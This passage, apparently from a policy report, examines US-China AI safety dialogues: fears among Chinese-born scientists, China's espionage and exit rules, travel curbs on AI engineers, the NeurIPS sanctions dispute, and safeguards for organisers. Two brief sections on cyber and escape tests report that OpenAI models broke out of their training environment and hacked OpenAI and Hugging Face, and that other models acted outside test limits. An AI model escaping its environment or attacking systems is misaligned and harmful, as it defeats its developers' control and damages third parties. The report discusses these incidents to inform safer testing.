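Of those asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent chose American investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian violence. Thirty-one per cent feared that someone might report their words to "the US or Chinese government", an answer that combines fear of the two governments. A 2021 survey of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities, led from the University of Michigan, separated these fears. About 11 per cent of its respondents feared that the Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators, while 56 per cent feared American investigations.

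The Michigan survey had 295 responses, a response rate of 32 per cent, and 59 per cent of respondents did not feel safe. In a third survey, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, 51 per cent of the Chinese scientists feared surveillance by the American government, but the response rate was only 6.8 per cent. Xie and colleagues find the agreement between the three surveys somewhat reassuring, though they accept that people hurt by the Initiative were probably more likely to answer theirs. The other two surveys could easily have had the same bias, in which case all three estimates would be too high despite agreeing.

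### Effects on collaboration and output

Publication records avoid this problem because they include people who would not answer a survey. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. From 2018, the NIH asked universities to investigate hundreds of scientists, largely for failing to disclose foreign support. About 90 per cent of the disclosed cases involved China.

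Jia and colleagues compared how the output of two groups of life scientists in the United States changed after 2018: 35,140 who had published with Chinese colleagues between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came from other countries. Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, so the estimated effect is the difference between the two declines. Scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 per cent fewer medical and life-science papers than they otherwise would have, and those papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations. The papers may have been worse, or other scientists may have become reluctant to cite them.

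The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic could have hurt people who worked with China more than others. The effect was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that the campaign affected many people who were not under investigation. Most of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some felt they had to choose between those projects and American grants, because a mistake on a form could now bring intense scrutiny.

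These findings are about laboratory work in the life sciences, whereas a scientist can attend a two-day dialogue on AI without sharing a grant or a laboratory. But attendance has also become harder for some Americans. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* reports that some universities restrict faculty from accepting flights, hotels and speaking fees from Chinese sources, or ban it outright, because they fear losing government research money.

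### AI researchers and scientists inside China

Xie and colleagues grouped AI researchers with other computer scientists and engineers and did not report separate results for them. After adjusting for rank, sex and other differences, they found that this group's odds of being afraid to conduct research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists.

Xie and colleagues used surnames and the addresses on published papers to trace Chinese scientists who had started their careers in the United States and moved to China. In engineering and computer science, the number who moved rose from 196 in 2018 to 298 in 2021. The China Initiative can explain only part of this increase, because the number had been rising since the early 2000s and Chinese universities were offering money and prestige. Song-Chun Zhu, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles,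 later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Commentators on Chinese social media sarcastically thanked President Trump for sending such people home.

Fear of American investigators could also affect who attends the dialogues. Chinese-born scientists in the United States might understand Chinese laboratories better than their colleagues do. If fear leads them to decline invitations, the American side could be left with people who speak no Chinese.

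Scientists inside China are the hardest group to survey, and their answers would be the best evidence about exposure. Truex says that he and Greitens left out scholars in mainland China because the subject was too sensitive, although those scholars face much heavier restrictions than foreigners do. China has had special rules for surveys with foreign involvement since 2004, and Chinese polling firms may be unwilling to ask certain questions. Respondents also have reason to doubt a promise of anonymity, because Chinese law can require the polling firm to help the intelligence services. Even contact with foreign academics can be sensitive, and Truex notes that in 2022 the authorities stopped five scholars in China from attending online events at an American conference on Asian studies.

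Researchers can ask dangerous questions indirectly, for example through a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have turned down a foreign invitation out of fear." If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second's is 1.8, about 30 per cent of respondents have probably turned down an invitation out of fear, and no individual has admitted it. But the method needs hundreds of respondents to give a useful estimate, and far fewer Chinese experts than that regularly attend the AI safety dialogues.

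Another approach is to study what scholars publish. Ning Leng of Georgetown University has combined interviews with an analysis of more than 5,000 publications by scholars in China and the United States from 1985 to 2022, according to idw's *Disappearing Research* (2025). The same method could show whether particular subjects disappear from Chinese AI safety papers after a new rule or an arrest. It would work less well for the dialogues, because much of the discussion is private and a subject that someone decided not to raise leaves no record.

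## Laws, travel controls and reported cases affecting Chinese participants

Scientists inside China are hard to survey, so the evidence about exposure consists mostly of laws, official warnings and press reports. The laws are public, but they do not show how often officials use them. Most of the press reports rely on anonymous sources.

### What counts as espionage

China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, effective that July. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the official English text, defines espionage in six parts. The third matters most to a scientist at a dialogue because it applies even when no foreign intelligence service is involved. Under it, a Chinese citizen can commit espionage by colluding with any foreign institution or individual and illegally handing over secrets, or unclassified documents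 and data "related to national security or interests".

Suppose a Chinese scientist tests an unreleased model, finds that it gives useful help with making a pathogen, and emails the results to a colleague in Oxford. Safety dialogues exist partly so that people can share such findings, but she has given a foreigner data that clearly relate to national security. Whether she has committed espionage depends on whether she provided the data "illegally" and whether two scientists who agree to compare results are "in collusion", and the law defines neither term. Under Article 38, secrecy officials decide in possible criminal cases whether something is a state secret or intelligence, but the article does not mention the broader category of other documents and data.

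She could also face punishment without a criminal trial. For espionage that falls short of a crime, the National People's Congress allowed state security officers to impose up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000), with a higher limit on the fine if the person made money from it. The same penalties apply to anyone who knowingly helps, for example by providing a room. An organisation risks a larger fine, and the officers can recommend that another authority revoke its registration, which could force a small private body such as Concordia AI to close. The person or organisation can ask for a review within 60 days and then go to court.

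Article 33 allows the Ministry of State Security (MSS) to stop citizens from leaving China if it thinks they "may" harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad. They need not have done anything wrong, and the law sets no maximum length for the exit ban.

The law largely lets officials decide which conversations with foreigners count as espionage, and a Chinese scientist has to guess how they will use that discretion. They do not treat every such conversation as espionage, since Chinese scientists publish thousands of papers with foreign co-authors.

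### Briefings, interviews and warnings

Scientists who travel abroad may also have to account for their trips. An April 2021 order from the Ministry of State Security (MSS) requires state security agencies to list organisations especially exposed to espionage, taking into account their sector, secrecy level and foreign contacts. The AI school of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an posted the order on its website (*Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021)). Listed organisations must brief staff before foreign trips, supervise them while they are away and interview them when they return. The order does not require the agencies to publish the list, so a foreigner cannot easily check whether a host is on it. Articles 14 and 15 call for similar briefings and interviews for researchers, university staff and students who go abroad for study or exchanges, whether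 or not their institution is listed.

A Tsinghua professor who flies to Venice for a dialogue should therefore expect an interview afterwards. The interview records would be the nearest Chinese equivalent of the reports Soviet delegates to Pugwash sent to Moscow. Their stated purpose is different, because the interviewer is supposed to find out whether a foreign spy approached the professor, not whether he delivered a message. But asking whom he met can serve both purposes, and his answer may include what an American said about testing models. The order does not show how many institutions hold these interviews or how seriously they take them.

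The MSS also uses its account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to warn the public about academic exchange. *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (Purbrick, 2025) describes an August 2025 post that tells two stories. In the first, a researcher surnamed Zhang met a foreign spy while touring a foreign university, accepted paid consulting work from him, sold him large amounts of classified data and was arrested. In the second, a Mr Liu, who had taken wildlife photographs for a foreign contact, grew suspicious when asked for more detail about the area, called the ministry's hotline and received a reward.

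Another post advised Chinese tourists not to tell foreigners where they work or what they research. A scientist who followed this advice could hardly attend a conference. The ministry has also warned about foreign "scholars" who do no real research, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's spy agency warns of foreigners posing as scholars, tourists*. Many legitimate participants in AI dialogues, such as foundation staff and former officials, would fit that description.

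The warnings have some basis. Purbrick notes that in May 2025 the CIA released two polished videos meant to recruit Chinese citizens, but he thinks the ministry also wants to make people suspicious of the West in general. Nobody appears to have measured whether the posts make scientists decline invitations, but they give a department head who has read them an easy reason to refuse permission for a trip.

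### Travel controls on AI specialists

Controls on AI specialists have tightened since early 2025. The published rules and the press reports describe different measures.

| Reported or in force | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Officials tell leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources, *The Wall Street Journal* |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds employees' passports | Unnamed sources, *The Information* |
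| May 2026 | Some specialists at private firms need approval to go abroad | Unnamed sources, *Bloomberg* |
| 15 September 2026 | Officials may stop people who break technology-export rules from leaving | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Some specialists' spouses and children need approval too | Unnamed sources, *Bloomberg* |

Chinese officials had two reasons for the February 2025 advice, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, a Reuters summary of the *Journal*'s report carried by The Korea Times. They feared that experts would give away secrets about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done in 2018 when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request. Executives who travelled anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities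 afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. This requirement is plausible because the MSS order of 2021 already prescribed something similar for researchers.

The *Journal* also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit that month. Foreigners at the summit could therefore meet CnAISDA, which made its debut there, but not Liang. He may have had his own reasons for declining.

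DeepSeek's staff had their passports confiscated in March 2025, though sources disagree about the date. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, dates the confiscation to March "earlier this year", but also says it happened shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir, and R1 came out in January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* was already reporting the confiscation in March 2025.

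It is less clear who gave the order. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* presents the order as a government measure that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had to carry out. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says nobody had confirmed whether the government or management was responsible. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time, and the number affected is unknown.

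The approval requirement reported in May 2026 went further. Some private-sector engineers had long had to report foreign trips, but did not necessarily need permission. Now the authorities were requiring some founders, researchers and executives to get approval before travelling abroad, and were choosing them for their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which reproduces the *Bloomberg* report, adds that nobody knew how many people this would affect. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

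Many outlets repeated the story, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) and The Next Web both rely on *Bloomberg*. The Next Web also says that researchers at more companies had to hand over their passports, and that the number of people affected was growing to several thousand. The *Bloomberg* text describes approval for trips, but does not mention the surrender of passports or say how many people are affected.

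In late September *Bloomberg* reported that the approval requirement had been extended to some families. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives needed approval even for short trips, though this was not a general ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) adds that, according to two of *Bloomberg*'s sources, agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement. If the report is right, a scientist abroad has more reason to be careful about what he says, because officials he displeases can also stop his family from travelling.

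### The exit and entry rules of September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation in July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) focused on safety warnings for travellers and did not mention technology. The important clause for AI researchers is in Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English. It allows the commerce ministry or another central department to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break rules on export control or the import and export of technology and this may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

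Some reports made the clause sound broader. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters story, opened by saying that the rules barred citizens "deemed a potential threat" to technological security, but the text also requires an actual violation. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the rules did not target ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also conclude that the regulation does not create a general approval system, and that officials may not keep someone in China merely because of their job or employer.

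That leaves a scientist with two sources of uncertainty. The first is that he may not know what counts as a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether "oral communications" could amount to a transfer of controlled technology, and to set clear limits before a trip on what employees may discuss. A technical conversation at a dialogue is at least close to the kind of case they have in mind. The second is the phrase "may endanger", which lets officials act before any harm occurs, as a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) pointed out.

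Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that the technology clause sets no time limit on a ban, whereas people who endanger national security through illegal acts abroad face bans of six months to three years after they return. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but not if doing so could affect national security, so a scientist might learn of a ban only at the airport.

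Article 3 affects the organisers of dialogues more directly. Border officials may question travellers about the purpose of their trip and demand documents and electronic data. Whoever issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. An organiser who describes a workshop on cyberattack tests as a "cultural visit" to keep it quiet could get the Chinese guest into trouble.

CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises on trade controls, says the regulation provides a clear legal basis for exit bans on security grounds. A Taiwanese official quoted by Reuters complained that it "legalised" practices that previously had no legal basis. Both may exaggerate the change, since Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law already allowed the MSS to stop people from leaving even if they had broken no rule.

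The approval requirement that *Bloomberg* reported is probably more important for dialogues than either provision, because it affects people who are not accused of wrongdoing. Its legal basis is unclear. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's own approval procedures and custody of passports from a formal ban that border officers enforce. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone whose employer is holding their passport.

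### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, Chinese researchers came under pressure from both China and the United States over the NeurIPS conference. On 23 March, the organisers published submission rules stating that American law required them to reject papers from sanctioned institutions, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database the organisers cited included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

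The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official body that funds scientists' travel, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST then stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend and said it would spend the money on conferences in China, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights and interests (CAST, 2026, *Statement*). It also stopped counting that year's NeurIPS papers in its own evaluations.

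The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the organisers apologised on 27 March. They had meant to apply only a much narrower sanctions list, aimed at people such as terrorists and drug traffickers. But The Wire China found in April that the fallout had continued.

The original rule would have hurt researchers at sanctioned companies, while the Chinese response hurt a different and probably larger group. Young scientists at unsanctioned universities, who had no part in either decision, could still submit papers but might lose travel money and credit towards promotion. Those who work in the United States instead may face the suspicion described in surveys of Chinese-born scientists.

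Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of the Chinese technology company Tencent publicly turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). They may have been angry about the rule or thought that accepting would look bad at home, but a refusal during a boycott is poor evidence of either motive.

The papers accepted for this December's conference in Sydney could show how much the boycott mattered. WIRED's count of joint American-Chinese papers at the two previous conferences provides a baseline. A sharp fall in such papers in 2026 would suggest that the dispute had discouraged collaboration, though the new travel controls could also have contributed.

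### Named cases

Few of the public reports name anyone punished after contact with foreigners, and the best-established case does not involve AI. In February 2022 Chinese officers detained Dong Yuyu, a senior columnist at the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, after he had lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison for espionage in November 2024. The trial was closed, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence. His family said that the judgment treated the Japanese embassy as an espionage organisation. If they are right, prosecutors did not need the broad third part of the legal definition of espionage.

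The closest case in AI concerns Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the sale. Several other outlets repeat this, but they cite the same newspaper. Beijing has publicly ordered the deal undone, which makes the report more plausible. However, the case involved the $2 billion sale of a company, so it is limited evidence of the risk to a scientist who attends a workshop.

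An unnamed founder of another major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing, according to the *Journal*. The report describes a restriction on contact rather than a punishment for it, and gives too little detail to check. The story of Zhang, the researcher who reportedly sold secrets, is even weaker evidence. The MSS is the only source, it gave no first name, employer or date, and it tells such stories to make a point. If the story is true, he committed a serious crime that most countries would punish.

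Foreign scholars can also be detained. Reuters reports that Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, an American citizen and expert on Myanmar, in June 2026 and accused him of endangering national security. The US government has classified his detention as wrongful. His case may frighten foreign visitors, but it is not evidence of what happens to the Chinese people they meet.

None of these people is known to have suffered for attending an AI safety dialogue. This is somewhat reassuring, because several participants are prominent and people would probably notice if they disappeared. But losing a promotion or being refused permission for the next trip would attract much less attention, and the person affected would have good reason not to complain to foreigners.

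### Who can still attend

The new travel controls mainly affect engineers and founders at private companies. Someone like the StepFun co-founder who signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025 might now have difficulty attending a meeting in Venice. University researchers in sensitive fields have needed permission to travel for years, according to *Bloomberg*. Many regular participants in the dialogues work at universities or state-backed laboratories and already know how to get approval, and some of them advise the government.

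Foreigners could also learn the most from these people about how Chinese companies test their models. A Tsinghua professor may know what the rules require, but an engineer at DeepSeek knows whether anyone follows them. Beijing therefore has a good reason to stop company engineers from travelling abroad while letting academics go.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a Singapore-based researcher, Li, who expected nearly the opposite pattern. He thought elite researchers and founders would keep moving across borders, while students and mid-career engineers would find it harder, and that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning know-how people rarely write down. He was talking about where people choose to live and work. For short trips, the *Bloomberg* reports suggest that being a top engineer is now a disadvantage. Being eminent and politically trusted probably still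 helps.

It is unclear whether the state picks participants for their loyalty. *Bloomberg*'s sources said that officials assessed how important people were to the country, and did not mention their opinions. But any approval system lets officials select for loyalty, and even a mild preference could mislead foreigners. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Chinese experts think their government's testing rules are too weak, and the other 60 support the rules. If officials approve 90% of the supporters and 30% of the critics, 54 supporters and 12 critics can travel. Critics would then make up about 18% of the Chinese experts foreigners met, less than half their true share.

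Selection also makes influence work easier, because a government that chooses the participants can get its views across without telling them what to say. Each participant can then truthfully deny having had instructions. Chinese rules provide for permission to travel and for interviews on return. It is unknown whether anyone also gives the delegates a message to deliver, as Moscow did for Pugwash.

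The travel controls are some evidence that Beijing does not see contact with Western AI researchers mainly as a chance to influence them. If it did, it would have little reason to keep so many persuasive engineers at home. It reportedly fears that they might reveal secrets or be detained abroad, so it seems to worry about leaks much as Washington does. But it could still send a few trusted advisers to influence foreigners while protecting the people who know the most.

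The effect on candour is harder to predict. A junior researcher who expects an interview on her return will probably avoid saying anything she would not want to repeat to the interviewer. A trusted senior figure can speak more freely. At the Capitol panel, Xue Lan admitted on a live broadcast that Chinese regulation had weaknesses, which a young engineer might not have risked. Trusted people also have access to officials, as Topchiev had to Khrushchev, so a foreigner with a warning for the Chinese government may do better to talk to Xue than to the engineer. The engineer's absence matters more to a foreigner who wants to know what Chinese companies actually do.

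Organisers could look for the effects of selection by comparing what Chinese delegates say abroad with what Chinese experts publish at home. If delegates to closed meetings never raise a criticism that appears regularly in Chinese journals, fear or the choice of delegates is probably narrowing the discussion. The comparison would miss criticisms that nobody dares to publish. Attendance lists would also help. If fewer company engineers attended after May 2026, that would fit the reports of tighter controls.

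Chinese participants don't need exit permission for meetings held in China, so engineers could attend a workshop in Shanghai more easily than one in Oxford. But the Counter-Espionage Law would still apply, and foreign participants would have to travel to a city whose government welcomes photographs with them.

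## Safeguards proposed for both sides

Organisers of AI dialogues decide whom to invite, where to meet, what to discuss and what to publish afterwards, though they cannot change China's exit rules or its espionage law. The most detailed advice comes from two guides by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Guest and colleagues explain how to run a dialogue, and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) covers what participants can discuss without leaking secrets.

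The advice rests on little evidence. Guest and colleagues drew on the Pugwash conferences, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, a series of workshops on AI ethics, handbooks for mediators of violent conflicts, and their own experience, which they call limited. Nobody appears to have compared AI dialogues that used a particular safeguard with those that did not.

### Legitimation: statements, venues and criticism

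Guest and colleagues suggest publishing a short statement after a dialogue, so that people in each country can see that experts in the other are worried too. But a statement also gives a host something to publicise. Participants can limit this risk by agreeing the exact text in both languages before they leave and publishing it themselves.

A fixed text makes distortion easier to prove, though it does not prevent it. Tsinghua's account of the Capitol panel changed what Senator Sanders had said, and readers could discover this because a full transcript existed. A closed meeting has no public transcript, so outsiders can check accounts of it only against the agreed text. A glossary would help with ambiguous words like *anquan*. Guest and colleagues cite a study suggesting that a shared glossary helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security.

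They also recommend neutral ground, and name Singapore and Switzerland as countries on fairly good terms with both sides. Experts from both sides met in Thailand in 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The date matters too, because the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 took place immediately before WAIC, which made it easy for officials to present the scientists as part of a larger celebration. If the dialogue had been held in Singapore in March, Shanghai would have lost most of its publicity photographs.

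Participants can also insist on their freedom to criticise. A scientist's visit does little to legitimise Chinese censorship if she publicly condemns it the same month. Guest and colleagues suggest asking participants to set aside wider disagreements about the two countries during the talks, though they admit this is a difficult trade-off. The request is reasonable if it applies only during the meeting. Organisers could test whether the freedom is real by counting how many past guests publicly criticised the host government and were later invited back.

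### Influence: partners, money and outside advice

ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, advised researchers in August 2025 to vet their collaborators and funding sources. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) gave universities similar advice and also recommended standard templates and reviews for research agreements.

A check might have exposed hidden ties like those Alex Joske alleges at the China Reform Forum. Open ties to the state are so common in China that an organiser can learn little from them. NCSC also lists unsolicited offers of paid conference trips abroad as a warning sign. Organisers of many honest dialogues pay for flights, so such an offer should prompt questions rather than automatic refusal.

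Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations that have no strong link to a political party and aren't known as especially hawkish or dovish. They cite Pugwash, which seems to have lost credibility in the United States because Cyrus Eaton paid for so much of it. Publishing who paid for what also lets outsiders ask about funding, a question the World Peace Council's own president could not answer. But disclosure doesn't guarantee goodwill. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, for example, used European charities' grants as evidence of foreign influence.

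AI scientists may not recognise a Party slogan or know which promises Beijing has made before, so an organiser should invite China specialists. Guest and colleagues want participants with a range of views about the other countries. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, has some evidence that this would change the discussion. In 2026 he asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for the official dialogue. He took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford report that looks for subjects the two countries already agree on.

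The former officials thought talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll had only 13 respondents, all Kimmel's contacts or people they referred, so it cannot show which group was right. But an organiser who invites only Track 2 regulars will probably hear the more hopeful view. It would also help to include a specialist who does not need a Chinese visa for her work, since surveys suggest that needing access makes some scholars cautious.

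Participants can also share notes with their own government, which may know things that contradict what they heard. ODNI asks researchers to tell the FBI about foreign actors who target their work, a much narrower request than reporting every conversation. Some groups volunteer more; Brookings wrote in 2024 that its team and its Tsinghua partners would support both governments through their dialogue.

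Guest and Williams suggest debriefs because participants may come home with an exaggerated idea of the other side's abilities. A debriefing by someone who stayed home could also catch a borrowed phrase or an unsupported assurance.

### Leakage: topics, papers and devices

Guest and Williams worry that participants may pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems, or reveal how capable their country's systems already are. Participants can reveal capabilities without sharing any technical detail. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its models could pose it. They may infer the same from a sudden increase in precautions.

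They propose agreeing on topics in advance. They consider it fairly safe to discuss lessons from regulation, standards for outside audits, red lines and research that is already public. They also approve some technical subjects, such as detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally, because progress there does little to make the system more useful.

They distinguish tests for offensive abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, from tests for abilities that would let a model escape human control, such as copying itself to another server. They think sharing methods for the second kind of test is safer, because a rival would struggle to use an uncontrollable model as a weapon.

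Events in 2026 have weakened this distinction. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how, in July, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an escape takes hacking skill, so practice on escape tests might also make a model better at attacking other people's computers.

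A simpler rule is to discuss only published material, which anyone can check by asking for the paper. Guest and Williams accept that participants would often learn more from experiments on unreleased systems. The supply of published material can also shrink. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, US officials reportedly told CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to pause publication of its test reports in June 2026. Washington is also developing a classified benchmark for cyber abilities. American participants who follow the rule will therefore have less to discuss.

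ODNI advises researchers to consult their institution's technology transfer office about export rules. Chinese participants need a similar review. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that Chinese rules in force since 1 July 2026 restrict cross-border technical guidance connected with prohibited exports. A Chinese engineer who explains an unpublished method in Singapore might therefore break Chinese law. Lawyers on both sides can reduce leakage and protect the Chinese speaker by reading the slides beforehand.

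Lawyers cannot review what people say in informal conversations, such as those at dinner. ODNI warns against "oversharing at conferences", and Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who are likely to follow the rules.

ODNI also tells travellers to secure their data. The easiest way is to carry a laptop with only the slides on it and leave phones outside the meeting room. Chinese participants have particular reason to do this, because border officials in China may demand electronic data. These precautions protect files and old messages, but not what a participant remembers.

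### Protecting Chinese participants

The usual safeguard is the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who attended the Thailand meeting, told DefenseScoop that "open and candid discussions" were the whole purpose of Track 2. The organisers of the Pugwash conferences also considered confidentiality essential.

The Chatham House Rule protects a Chinese scientist from newspapers and online abuse better than from her own government. It will not help her much if state security officers interview her when she returns. Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could hide participants' names from governments, and do not think they should try. They suggest that organisers consider withholding some names from the public and say openly that they are doing so.

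Holding a meeting in a third country makes it harder for the Chinese authorities to control the event and its publicity, but a Chinese engineer may be unable to get permission to leave the country. Wherever the meeting is held, prior approval from her employer, and from the authorities if they require it, makes it harder for anyone to claim later that she acted secretly. Approval does not protect her completely, because officials can change their minds. The organiser can help by sending an accurate invitation early enough for her to get permission.

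Organisers should warn participants before any publicity. If a closed discussion becomes a live broadcast, every speaker should have a new chance to refuse. Some will want to appear publicly, because public work on safety can increase an expert's standing. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi agreed to appear live before an American senator.

Chinese invitees should decide how much risk to accept, because they know their own position better than a Western funder does. To decide, they need to know who is paying for the event, who else is coming and whether other participants will brief their governments. They should also be able to decline, or keep their names off a statement, without giving a reason. Their choices may affect their colleagues or families, but it would be presumptuous for foreign organizers to exclude them for their own good without asking.

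### Conflicts between safeguards

A suspicious member of Congress would want to see the funding, the guest list and a record of who said what. An organiser can publish the funding, the hosts, the agenda and the names of foreign participants who agree. Publishing every Chinese name could harm people who had agreed only to a private discussion. The organiser could instead describe the Chinese guests only by role, such as four university researchers and two company engineers. That may still identify them in such a small field, and critics could not check whether the guests also advised a ministry.

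Official approval protects the people who receive it, but it also lets the state keep critics at home. Organisers can reduce this effect by inviting individuals by name instead of asking a Chinese institution to send a delegation. They could also publish how many invited people did not get permission, without naming them. This would give outsiders some information about selection, but it might annoy the authorities and make future approvals less likely.

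Confidentiality helps participants speak candidly, but it also makes conspiracy theories more believable. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, invited journalists because he did not want the public to see it as "a secretive meeting of scientists". He thought their presence made the conference's recommendations more legitimate, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted those recommendations. Guest and colleagues think that confidentiality is still better for the AI dialogues they have in mind. The Capitol panel is some evidence for their view, because critics called it part of an influence campaign even though it was completely public. The transcript was useful for answering that accusation but did not prevent it.

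Sharing notes can also endanger Chinese guests. A Chinese scientist whose American colleague briefs the US government may look like an intelligence source, even if she said nothing secret. One compromise is a single summary without names that all participants can give to their own governments. Honest participants would then have a document they could show officials on either side, though anyone could still privately report more.

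### A two-day workshop on cyberattack tests

How to test AI models for cyberattack ability is a difficult subject for a meeting with Chinese institutions. Guest and colleagues advise against spending much time on military uses such as cyberattacks, because they encourage participants to think about rivalry. The Asia Society considers the subject particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. In November 2026 Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne.

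Both countries have a practical reason to discuss safety tests. The German Marshall Fund reports that since July, models from companies including Google and China's Moonshot have acted outside the tests' intended limits. The workshop should therefore concentrate on how to run a test safely and what to do with the result, and should exclude how to get the best hacking performance from a model.

| Session | Discuss | Leave out |
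|---|---|---|
| First morning | Published accounts of the 2026 escapes | Incidents that a company has not disclosed |
| First afternoon | General ways to isolate a model, and who may stop a test | Weaknesses in a particular company's defences |
| Second morning | Who should see results before release, and what should delay it | Test tasks, scores of unreleased models, and prompts that improve performance |
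| Second afternoon | An invented incident, and when each side would alert the other | Real networks and their flaws |

A simulation of an invented incident is worth half a day. China-US Focus, an online magazine, describes simulations as an especially valuable part of past expert exchanges. They also let participants discuss a crisis without disclosing a real one.

Eight participants could come from China, eight from the United States and four from elsewhere. The organiser should try to recruit company engineers as well as professors, because people who run tests matter most. The other four are hard to choose because, as Guest and colleagues note, India is the only one of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, apart from the United States and China, that is not a clear US ally. Two Indians, a Singaporean and a Brazilian would make the group look less like an American coalition.

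The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, so a lawyer should check what contact is permitted before anyone from the academy is invited. In March 2026, the NeurIPS organisers misread sanctions rules, which caused considerable trouble.

At least two of the American participants in the workshop should be China specialists, and one of them should be sceptical of such meetings. The chair needs enough technical knowledge to interrupt a speaker who strays into a forbidden subject. Serving officials should not attend, because they would make others more guarded, but both governments should know about the workshop.

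Singapore is the best venue for a workshop on testing for hacking. More Chinese engineers could attend in Shanghai, but foreign experts would then be carrying sensitive knowledge into China, and local officials might want a photograph with them. Shanghai might be the better choice for a less sensitive subject, such as the definition of an AI incident. The invitation should state the subject plainly, in case Chinese border officials ask about it.

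Nobody would record the sessions. On the second afternoon, the participants would agree on a summary of about three pages, in English and Chinese, with no names. They would know from the start that any of them may give it to an employer or government. A Chinese engineer could take it to her interview at home, and an American could give it to the Commerce Department.

The public statement should be shorter, and the organiser should publish it after everyone has returned home. It would name the funder, describe the participants in general terms and list any points of agreement. It would name participants only with their written consent. It would praise neither government's AI policy and would say that attendance was not an endorsement. If an institution later misdescribed the event, the organiser would publish a correction.

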